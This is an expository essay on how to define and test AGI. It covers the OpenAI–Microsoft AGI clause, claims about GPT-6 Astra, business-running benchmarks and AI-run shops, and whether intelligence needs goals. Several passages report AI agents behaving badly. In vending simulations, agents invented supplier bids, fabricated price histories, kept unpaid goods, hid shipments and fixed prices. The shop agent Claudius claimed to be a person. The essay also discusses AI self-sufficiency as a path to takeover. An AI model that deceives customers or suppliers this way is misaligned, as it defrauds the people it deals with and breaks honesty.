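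A loose definition of AGI doesn't depend on exams that can become obsolete, but people can't agree on whether it has been met. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Its definition was close to the ordinary one, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 52.4 per cent thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and, more importantly, no observation would show which group is right.

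The Forecasting Research Institute's question is a sensible compromise because it fixes in advance what the AI is compared with, the share of tasks and the cost, but leaves the final judgement to a panel that can use the best tests available at the time. It could go further by committing the panel to trials on jobs chosen at the last minute, as Ng proposes. Forecasters would still have to predict how the panel will vote, but Metaculus users already have that problem whenever a result is disputed.

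## Declaring AGI: the OpenAI and Microsoft clause and the claims for GPT-6 Astra

Forecasters have very little at stake in a dispute over whether AGI has arrived, but OpenAI and Microsoft had much more. For almost seven years, their agreements made some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on AGI not having arrived. The companies dropped that condition in April 2026. In September, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia both suggested that AGI had arrived, but neither specified a test for it.

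### The clause and its judges

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power and announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter provided the public definition of AGI, which was systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would declare when its systems had met that definition.

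This gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early, because a declaration would free it from Microsoft's claims. Microsoft had the opposite motive. The charter's definition is so loose that each company could have argued its side in good faith.

A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly defined AGI by profit. According to Willison, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Willison quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which described documents OpenAI had given to investors.

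This is a reasonable contract term, because Microsoft was one of those investors and would keep its rights until OpenAI could earn enough to pay what it owed. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company that made $20 billion a year in profit from a system that only did bookkeeping would reach $100 billion in five years, even though the system had no general intelligence. If competition from equally good systems cut that profit to $2 billion a year, reaching the same total would take fifty years, although the system was no worse. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would have to estimate before the money came in.

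In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). In its announcement, OpenAI didn't name the panel's members, define AGI or say what evidence would be enough. OpenAI could still delay a verdict by not making a declaration, but it now needed the panel's agreement to reach one.

Less now depended on whether the panel verified AGI, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel had verified AGI, those rights would have stopped being exclusive and the revenue-sharing agreement would have ended. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would have expired after 2030 anyway. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to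 want a strict panel.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and now runs through 2032 whatever happens. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

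| Version | What had to happen | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | AI meets the contract's definition, which the announcement did not give | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies |
| February 2026 | No change | No change |
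| April 2026 | A fixed date passes | Nobody |

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. A disagreement about AGI doesn't seem to have caused the change. But in the new terms, both companies accepted calendar dates, which don't need a panel to verify them.

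### The September claims

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he also said people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In a later interview, he said that for him personally, "we're there".

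These were one executive's opinions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. A year earlier, lawyers might have had to decide whether Brockman's remarks counted as a declaration under the Microsoft contract, but by September 2026 no term of that contract depended on such a declaration.

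OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been less consistent. In late 2025 he said, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to the NDTV opinion piece *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. Around the time of Astra's launch he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on 7 September that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang had already claimed in March that AGI existed. Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* adds that he told investors in August that AGI had arrived "for many tasks". This qualification is odd because a system that manages only some tasks may not be general. Huang's financial interest in chip sales doesn't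 make him wrong, but he gave outsiders no way to check his claim.

Researchers who responded mostly applied their own criteria. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than people read in a lifetime, let alone the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, years before Astra, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

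### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published a more systematic review, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the review separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence.

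The direct evidence includes Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize measured independently. OpenAI itself reported many of the others:

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, with tools allowed | 57.2% |
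| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

Astra scores close to perfect on some of the hardest mathematics tests but below half on office-style workflows. The workflows matter more under the charter's definition, because most paid work is more like them than like mathematics.

The AGI Society's evidence on conversation and on the Lovelace test of originality comes only from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both passed Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, so Astra probably could too, at least with suitable instructions. The Lovelace result is easier to extend to Astra, because developers can't explain a newer model's output in detail any better than an older one's.

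The review's proposals also include Wozniak's coffee test and benchmarks for robots and driverless cars, which a language model cannot attempt without extra equipment. Astra's ability is unknown where nobody has tested it, and Diario TI points out that this is different from a demonstrated failure.

The review also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The result is some evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only the help with formalising and verifying the proof is evidence about Astra.

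The society concluded that the published evidence was not enough to say that Astra had reached AGI. That conclusion is fair, since the claim came with no stated test, but it doesn't establish what evidence would have been enough. People who propose tests for AGI have incompatible ideas of what it is, so a system might pass one group's written exam and still fail another group's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

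*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reached the opposite verdict with a lower standard. Its first stage, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision and to carry out related tasks over several days. Its analysts say that Astra qualifies, though they admit that what it learns lasts only for one session and that it collaborates unreliably. This standard drops most of what the charter means by "highly autonomous", because it allows close supervision, and most of what people usually mean by "general", because it allows a single domain.

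### Marcus's reply and the ten tasks

In a first reaction quoted by gleem in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, Gary Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and said several reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he has long argued that AI needs *symbolic world models*, and Astra appeared to use them. These are explicit descriptions of a situation that a program can update step by step. The shorthand Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games is a simple example of such a model.

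Huang's claim was another matter. According to Xataka, Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence for it. He also referred to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about the characters
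- do much the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write books of Pulitzer Prize quality
- write screenplays of Oscar quality
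- make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The threshold is eight of the ten tasks, a score the AGI Society describes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work with little or no human involvement. A system that completed the other seven would still need at least one of these three to pass, and almost no human can match that kind of achievement. Passing would therefore be impressive evidence of general intelligence, though a system could fail without falling short of ordinary people.

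Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but those are small turn-based puzzles, and the listed task covers almost any video game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, though success with one proof doesn't show that it could handle any proof in the literature. Judges would also have to agree on what counts as Pulitzer quality. Even so, Marcus and Brundage wrote their conditions down in advance, so either of them could turn out to be wrong.

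In September 2025 Altman proposed a single achievement as a test of general intelligence. He asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model would count if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so, and Deutsch agreed that it would. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that solving quantum gravity wouldn't show mastery of a wide range of subjects.

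### From AGI to superintelligence

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread out as regularly as they can be. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* says the work took about six weeks and produced some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

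Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported on 23 November that the proof had not been checked, but according to other accounts it already had been. CzechCrunch reports that the Lean community confirmed within a day that the code proves the original statement without hidden assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the proof is correct.

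Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, a larger claim than Huang's. He didn't identify the model or give specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One commenter answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. Chollet would count those years as prior knowledge or experience, so LeCun's comparison is less damaging to Musk's claim than it first appears.

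Musk judged AI by its best result and LeCun by one of its worst. The proof is strong evidence of exceptional mathematical ability when a skilled mathematician guides the system, but it is little evidence of breadth. Driving is a poor test of a language model, but LeCun's example counts against any claim that machines now surpass people at everything.

Other industry leaders say AGI or superintelligence is still to come. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the proof by writing that superintelligence was coming soon. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists the gaps he had identified that April, including memory, consistent reasoning, and continuous learning from experience. His criterion is stricter than Huang's because it requires a machine to have the full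 range of human cognitive abilities.

### Whether AGI would be a milestone

Both the clause and the September claims treat AGI as something that happens at a particular moment. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that it doesn't. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked the first time and had immediate consequences when used. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to change very little at first.

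Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will be hard to recognise because each kind of definition has a problem. Definitions based on impact, like the charter's, depend on the world as well as the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so researchers can't settle the question with a laboratory test. Definitions based on inner workings require researchers to observe things they don't yet know how to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems to score well on the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI meaningfully only in retrospect, which is close to what Brockman said about looking back in a couple of years.

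They expect slow effects because businesses must build products around a new technology, train staff and reorganise, and governments must adapt the law. This took decades with electricity and computers. They also distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, what people allow it to do. A model that could run a bank's trading desk has no power over the bank until someone gives it access to the accounts. So they reject the idea that humans inevitably lose control once AI reaches a critical level of capability.

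Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, says investors didn't care about Huang's declaration, and that economists would expect explosive growth to show up in real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. But investors' reaction is only weak evidence about whether AGI has arrived, because they may not have believed Huang or may have learned nothing new from his post.

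The argument about slow adoption depends on how much firms will have to reorganise to use AI. A firm can hire an accountant without redesigning its business. If an AI could join in the same way, learn the firm's habits and ask sensible questions, adoption might take months. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of such "drop-in replacements", because they think AI has to be made useful separately in each field. The Remote Labor Index supports them for now, since the best systems fail on about four-fifths of its projects. A system that could pass Ng's test in many jobs would be strong evidence against them.

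Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no capability threshold will have sudden effects is also less secure than their claim about the word "AGI". OpenAI says Astra crossed the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, meaning that it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. Business Standard reports that OpenAI restricted the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of approved users. Crossing a threshold for one specific ability therefore led to action, while announcing AGI did not. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something similar when they recommend early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement in AI, which they say definitions of AGI don't capture.

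### Values in the definition, and the case for a threshold

Another objection is that people can't define AGI without deciding what matters to them. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a joke cruel, for example, describes its effect and also criticises it. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise involves a judgement about which behaviour is good.

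They find such judgements throughout definitions of AGI. The charter counts only economically valuable work, which implies that other work is less important. Excluding physical tasks implies that mental skills matter more than manual ones. Comparing one system with one person leaves out how much people achieve in groups. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI already existed, they implied that arithmetic and factual accuracy, which models were then bad at, were less important.

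Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when experts present these choices as purely technical, or when large companies make them for everyone else, but they don't regard the choices themselves as mistakes. They want more people to take part in making them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a related point about Astra when she asked Information Age why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all.

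The main argument for keeping a shared threshold is practical. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, like the numbered levels of automation for cars. *Unsocial Intelligence* replies that these purposes may need different standards. It also warns that institutions reorganise around whatever they measure, as universities have done with rankings.

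A threshold that depends on values needs to be chosen carefully, but it can still give a factual answer. A government's poverty line reflects a view of what people need, yet statisticians can count how many people fall below it. Similarly, people can disagree about whether Marcus and Brundage chose the right ten tasks and still agree that a system has done six of them. Brockman and Huang set no threshold, so they never have to say what would prove them wrong.

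Different purposes still call for different criteria. OpenAI and Microsoft needed to know when payments would stop, and dates settled that better than any definition of intelligence. A rule about dangerous hacking needs a test of hacking ability. A broad AGI threshold is more useful for long-range forecasts, because nobody can be sure years in advance which narrower abilities will matter.

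## Running a business without human direction

In the tests of paid work, a client or employer has already decided what needs doing. Someone who starts a business has to decide that alone, find customers and deal with the results of earlier decisions. Some people think running a business is a better test of an AI system. Since 2025, AI systems have run several real shops, often at a loss.

### A million dollars, or a billion

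Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "modern Turing test" in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. As Fortune (2023) described it, an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by thinking up a new product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the product for sale. This would show whether the AI can set goals and carry out a long plan, which a few minutes of conversation can't.

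Suleyman calls a system with these abilities "artificial capable intelligence" and considers it a milestone on the way to AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports that he expected AI to create and sell products by itself within two years.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman told Jensen Huang that he would count an AI as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars (Geo News, 2026). Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." His example was an AI agent that creates an app which millions of people use for a while before it "kind of dies away" (R&D World). He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

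That qualification removes most of the claim. Fridman asked about running a company, but Huang described a single hit app that nobody has to keep running. His example was also hypothetical. A company's valuation is only what investors think its future profits are worth, so an app could briefly be valued at a billion dollars without ever making money.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, built a simulation to find out whether a language model could keep a very simple business going. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find wholesalers online and order from them by email, and another language model wrote their replies. The model being tested used a helper program to fill the machine, change prices and collect the cash. A formula calculated each day's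 sales from factors such as the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or less if the model failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

Each step is easy, so the simulation mainly tests whether a model can go months without losing track. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended below the $500 it started with. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still leaving its account. Such breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's short-term memory filled up, so a lack of memory space doesn't seem to explain them.

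The second version lasts a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores a model by the money it has at the end. The September 2026 results below come from two Andon Labs sources: the official leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2*, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| System | Average final balance | Share of estimate for a strong human strategy |
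|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The last column compares each balance with about $63,000, which is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could make, not a score that a person achieved. The choice of comparator matters because the human in the first version had never seen the task before, and a model could easily beat a beginner while leaving most of the available money unearned.

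Opus 5.5 leads the Remote Labor Index but made less money than the older Opus 5. This might mean that completing a client's project and running a shop take different abilities. It could also be chance, because the difference of about $1,900 is smaller than the margin of ±$2,094 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

### Real shops

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed "Claudius", run a shop in a real office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

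The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. For part of two days it claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer and red tie to deliver orders.

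Claudius also gave a staff discount, even though almost all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is probably the most telling failure, because Claudius could explain what was wrong with the discounts and still didn't learn to stop giving them, which a new shop assistant would have done after one conversation.

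Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic had less success with an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which it added to impose discipline. Seymour Cash approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

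By this stage Claudius handled honest customers fairly well, and most of its problems came from people trying to cause them. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. After a muddled vote on what to name the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. Futurism reports that when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got their own machine with $1,000 to spend, the AI running it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. A system that believes whatever people tell it isn't ready to work alone, because any shopkeeper will meet some dishonest customers, even if few face a building full of people competing to trick them.

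Andon Labs moved on to a proper shop in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says the company took a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chose the goods, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 people and hired staff. Luna also predicted a profit within three months. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders said this was unlikely, though they expected better models to manage it eventually.

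The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for those months was $30,000, so the choice of an expensive street may explain some of the loss. Luna also approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, which probably added to the loss. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of finding no customers there in September.

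Luna started with the same sum as in Suleyman's test, but people had already decided that it would run a shop. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* comes closer to what he proposed, because the AI systems devise their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The first eight ventures listed, which include a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Most businesses lose money at first, so these figures show only that no system had succeeded quickly.

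### Profit as evidence of intelligence

Profit depends partly on luck. A machine that put its $100,000 on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would pass Suleyman's test one time in ten. If a developer ran 20 copies this way, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one passed, and the developer could announce only that result.

Whether a system passes also depends on how much money the business starts with, how large its market is and how long it has. Astra turned $500 into $15,515, about 31 times as much, while Suleyman asks for ten times. But the sales of one vending machine are limited, and the same $15,015 profit on $100,000 would be a return of 15 per cent. Hackaday (2023) joked that a spreadsheet for picking investment funds could pass the test if it had long enough, and at 7 per cent a year it would take about 34 years. The original test rules this out by requiring a new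 product. Suleyman's shorter version of January 2026, reported by Agarwal (2026) in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, mentions neither a product nor a deadline.

A deadline and repeated trials would deal with much of this, especially if human owners got the same money in the same market. Examining decisions as well as the final balance would also help. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final results alone don't explain much about why a system succeeded or failed, and that other researchers now trace gains and losses to particular actions. A sensible owner in a bad location might lose money without making a mistake, but turning down $100 for a $15 pack of drinks was a mistake regardless of the month's results.

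Hackaday also objected that most people would fail the test. Children would, although a ten-year-old can learn an enormous range of things. Passing therefore can't be a requirement for general intelligence, but passing repeatedly could still be good evidence of it. Failure would be more informative if the test were easier. Many people with no special talent keep a small shop open for a year without losing money, so an AI that repeatedly couldn't would lack something those people have.

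Fraud is a more serious problem, because the better simulated results partly depend on it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs found that in the September runs, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

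Suleyman's January wording requires the AI to make the money "legally", which excludes some of this. Deceiving people successfully does take intelligence, since the deceiver has to keep track of what the other side knows. But a real supplier could sue or warn other suppliers, and a trick that makes money for one simulated year might ruin a business over ten real ones. Cheating also isn't necessary for a good score. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices and refunding customers, although it did join in price-fixing.

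### Labour, management and ownership

People can take part in an economy by supplying labour, managing someone else's money, or owning things and making contracts in their own name. These roles provide quite different evidence about intelligence.

A worker shows that they can do the tasks they are given. A manager also has to decide which tasks are worth doing, remember decisions made months ago, notice when a plan is failing and deal with people whose interests conflict with the owner's. Management is therefore much better evidence that a system is "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's definition requires. In every AI-run shop described above, the AI acted as a manager.

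Whether these systems ran a business depends on who made the decisions, rather than on who held the accounts or signed the contracts. Claudius had to check with a human before each purchase, even in the second phase. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) says that Andon Labs signed the lease on Luna's shop, owns the business through a subsidiary and formally employs the staff. A sceptic could say that the systems therefore didn't really run anything, but human managers also spend an owner's money and work under contracts that somebody else signed.

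The same article describes a case in which humans did part of the managing. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lab eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for a policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Any company might require people to carry out a dismissal as a formality, but by prompting Luna, the lab did the part of the job Luna had failed to do, which was noticing the problem. A fair test would therefore let people sign papers and carry boxes, but count each time they made a judgement for the system.

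Ownership adds almost no evidence of intelligence. Even a baby can inherit a house, and whether an AI can own property depends on its legal rights, not its ability. Owners do bear their own losses, and it would be useful to know how an AI behaves when nobody will rescue it. But the people running a trial could test that by agreeing not to step in, without any change in the law.

### AI systems that could survive without people

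In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a more demanding criterion, a *self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, with all the machinery they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra argued that AGI had not yet been reached, and gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something useful that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. But she finds the term "AGI" too vague to be worth fighting over, and thought her milestone would be harder to dispute.

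To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to use robots to repair power stations and data centers. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make new chips and build data centers for them. Eventually they would need new sources of energy and materials, and new science to find them. Cotra thinks such a population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

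Cotra's milestone depends on what people have let AI do as well as on what it can do. If humans still maintained the power stations, the systems might fail for lack of robots, however intelligent they were. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. She also chose the milestone to help forecast whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. The dependence on deployment is a drawback for judging intelligence alone, since a ban on robots in power stations would delay the milestone without making any system less capable.

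Bacteria copy themselves indefinitely without intelligence, so self-copying by these systems would be evidence of intelligence only because of how much they would have to understand to do it. No individual could keep a chip industry running, so Cotra's criterion compares AI with a whole civilisation, and an AI could match any individual and still fall far short of it.

Nobody can run the full test, but engineers could try parts of it. For example, they could leave a power station or a chip factory to AI and robots for a year and record every time someone had to go in. The result might still be hard to interpret. Cotra expects a period when AI systems and robots do most of the work, a few people still help, and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them.

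## Whether general intelligence requires goals and desires

The AI agent Luna ran Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, but people chose that goal for it, rented the shop and supplied the money. Some researchers think a system that depends on people for its goals can't be generally intelligent, however well it pursues them. Others think intelligence is the ability to find good answers and plans, wherever the goals come from.

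### Four possible requirements

The claim that AGI needs "goals" or "agency" can mean at least four things:

- *Pursuing a given goal*: the system works towards an outcome that someone else chose, such as running a shop.
- *Setting intermediate steps*: it works out what it must achieve along the way, as Luna did by advertising for staff.
- *Originating final goals*: it adopts an aim of its own and pursues it for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. Luna would have done this if it had given up retail to grow orchids, and not because orchids sell well.
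- *Having desires*: it has states that move it to bring something about. Accounts differ on whether these must involve feeling.

Someone can have a desire without having originated it, since nobody decides to be thirsty. Conversely, a program might pick a project at random each morning and work on it all day. No person would have chosen its goals, but few people would say it wanted anything.

Most of the tests described so far give the system a goal, and the longer ones also require intermediate steps. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the goals also come from outside the system, as rewards. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether general intelligence requires goals and desires that originate in the system itself.

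### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues concede that today's language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that the Oracle of Delphi would still be intelligent if it answered accurately but only when asked. They add that intelligence and autonomy are easy to confuse because people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

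The example is a good argument against requiring original final goals. Suppose a bakery owner asks the Oracle how to get out of debt. A good answer might be to drop the wholesale contracts, renegotiate the rent and then open on Sundays. To produce it, the Oracle has to work out intermediate steps and check that they fit together, but it doesn't have to care about the bakery.

It is less clear that the Oracle would be *generally* intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that the paper's discussion of aliens and brains in vats slides from "intelligence" to "general intelligence", and the same complaint applies here. An Oracle that gave perfect advice might be unable to carry out any of it. If general intelligence includes finishing a month-long project, the Oracle hasn't shown general intelligence.

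It is also unclear how the Oracle could know so much. An essay on Big Think argues that general intelligence won't arise in systems that only receive data, because learning what causes what requires intervening. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but holding the needle up doesn't prevent the storm. This is a good argument that the system must be able to act, but it doesn't show that the system needs aims of its own. A laboratory assistant can run experiments that somebody else chose, and the Oracle could learn from the results.

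### People who lose their initiative

Some people keep their intelligence after losing almost all their initiative. This happens in a rare condition called auto-activation deficit, which usually follows damage to structures deep in both halves of the brain. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing and later report that their minds were empty. They can often respond normally when someone asks them a question or gives them a task, and some still do well on intelligence tests. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described such patients in the 1980s.

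These patients are better evidence than the Oracle, which is hypothetical. They show that someone can reason well without starting things unprompted. But like Hawking, who developed his mind before he lost most movement, they grew up with ordinary curiosity and ambitions, so they don't show that a mind could become generally intelligent without them. They may also still have desires that no longer lead to action. And a person who has to be told to get dressed has lost initiative that matters for living independently, even if their test scores are unchanged.

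### New situations and new goals

Conner's main objection is that the *Nature* piece doesn't address a plausible alternative view, which is that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, "form new goals in response to novel situations", and pursue those goals adaptively. If that is right, he says, language models lack general intelligence and can't in principle attain it.

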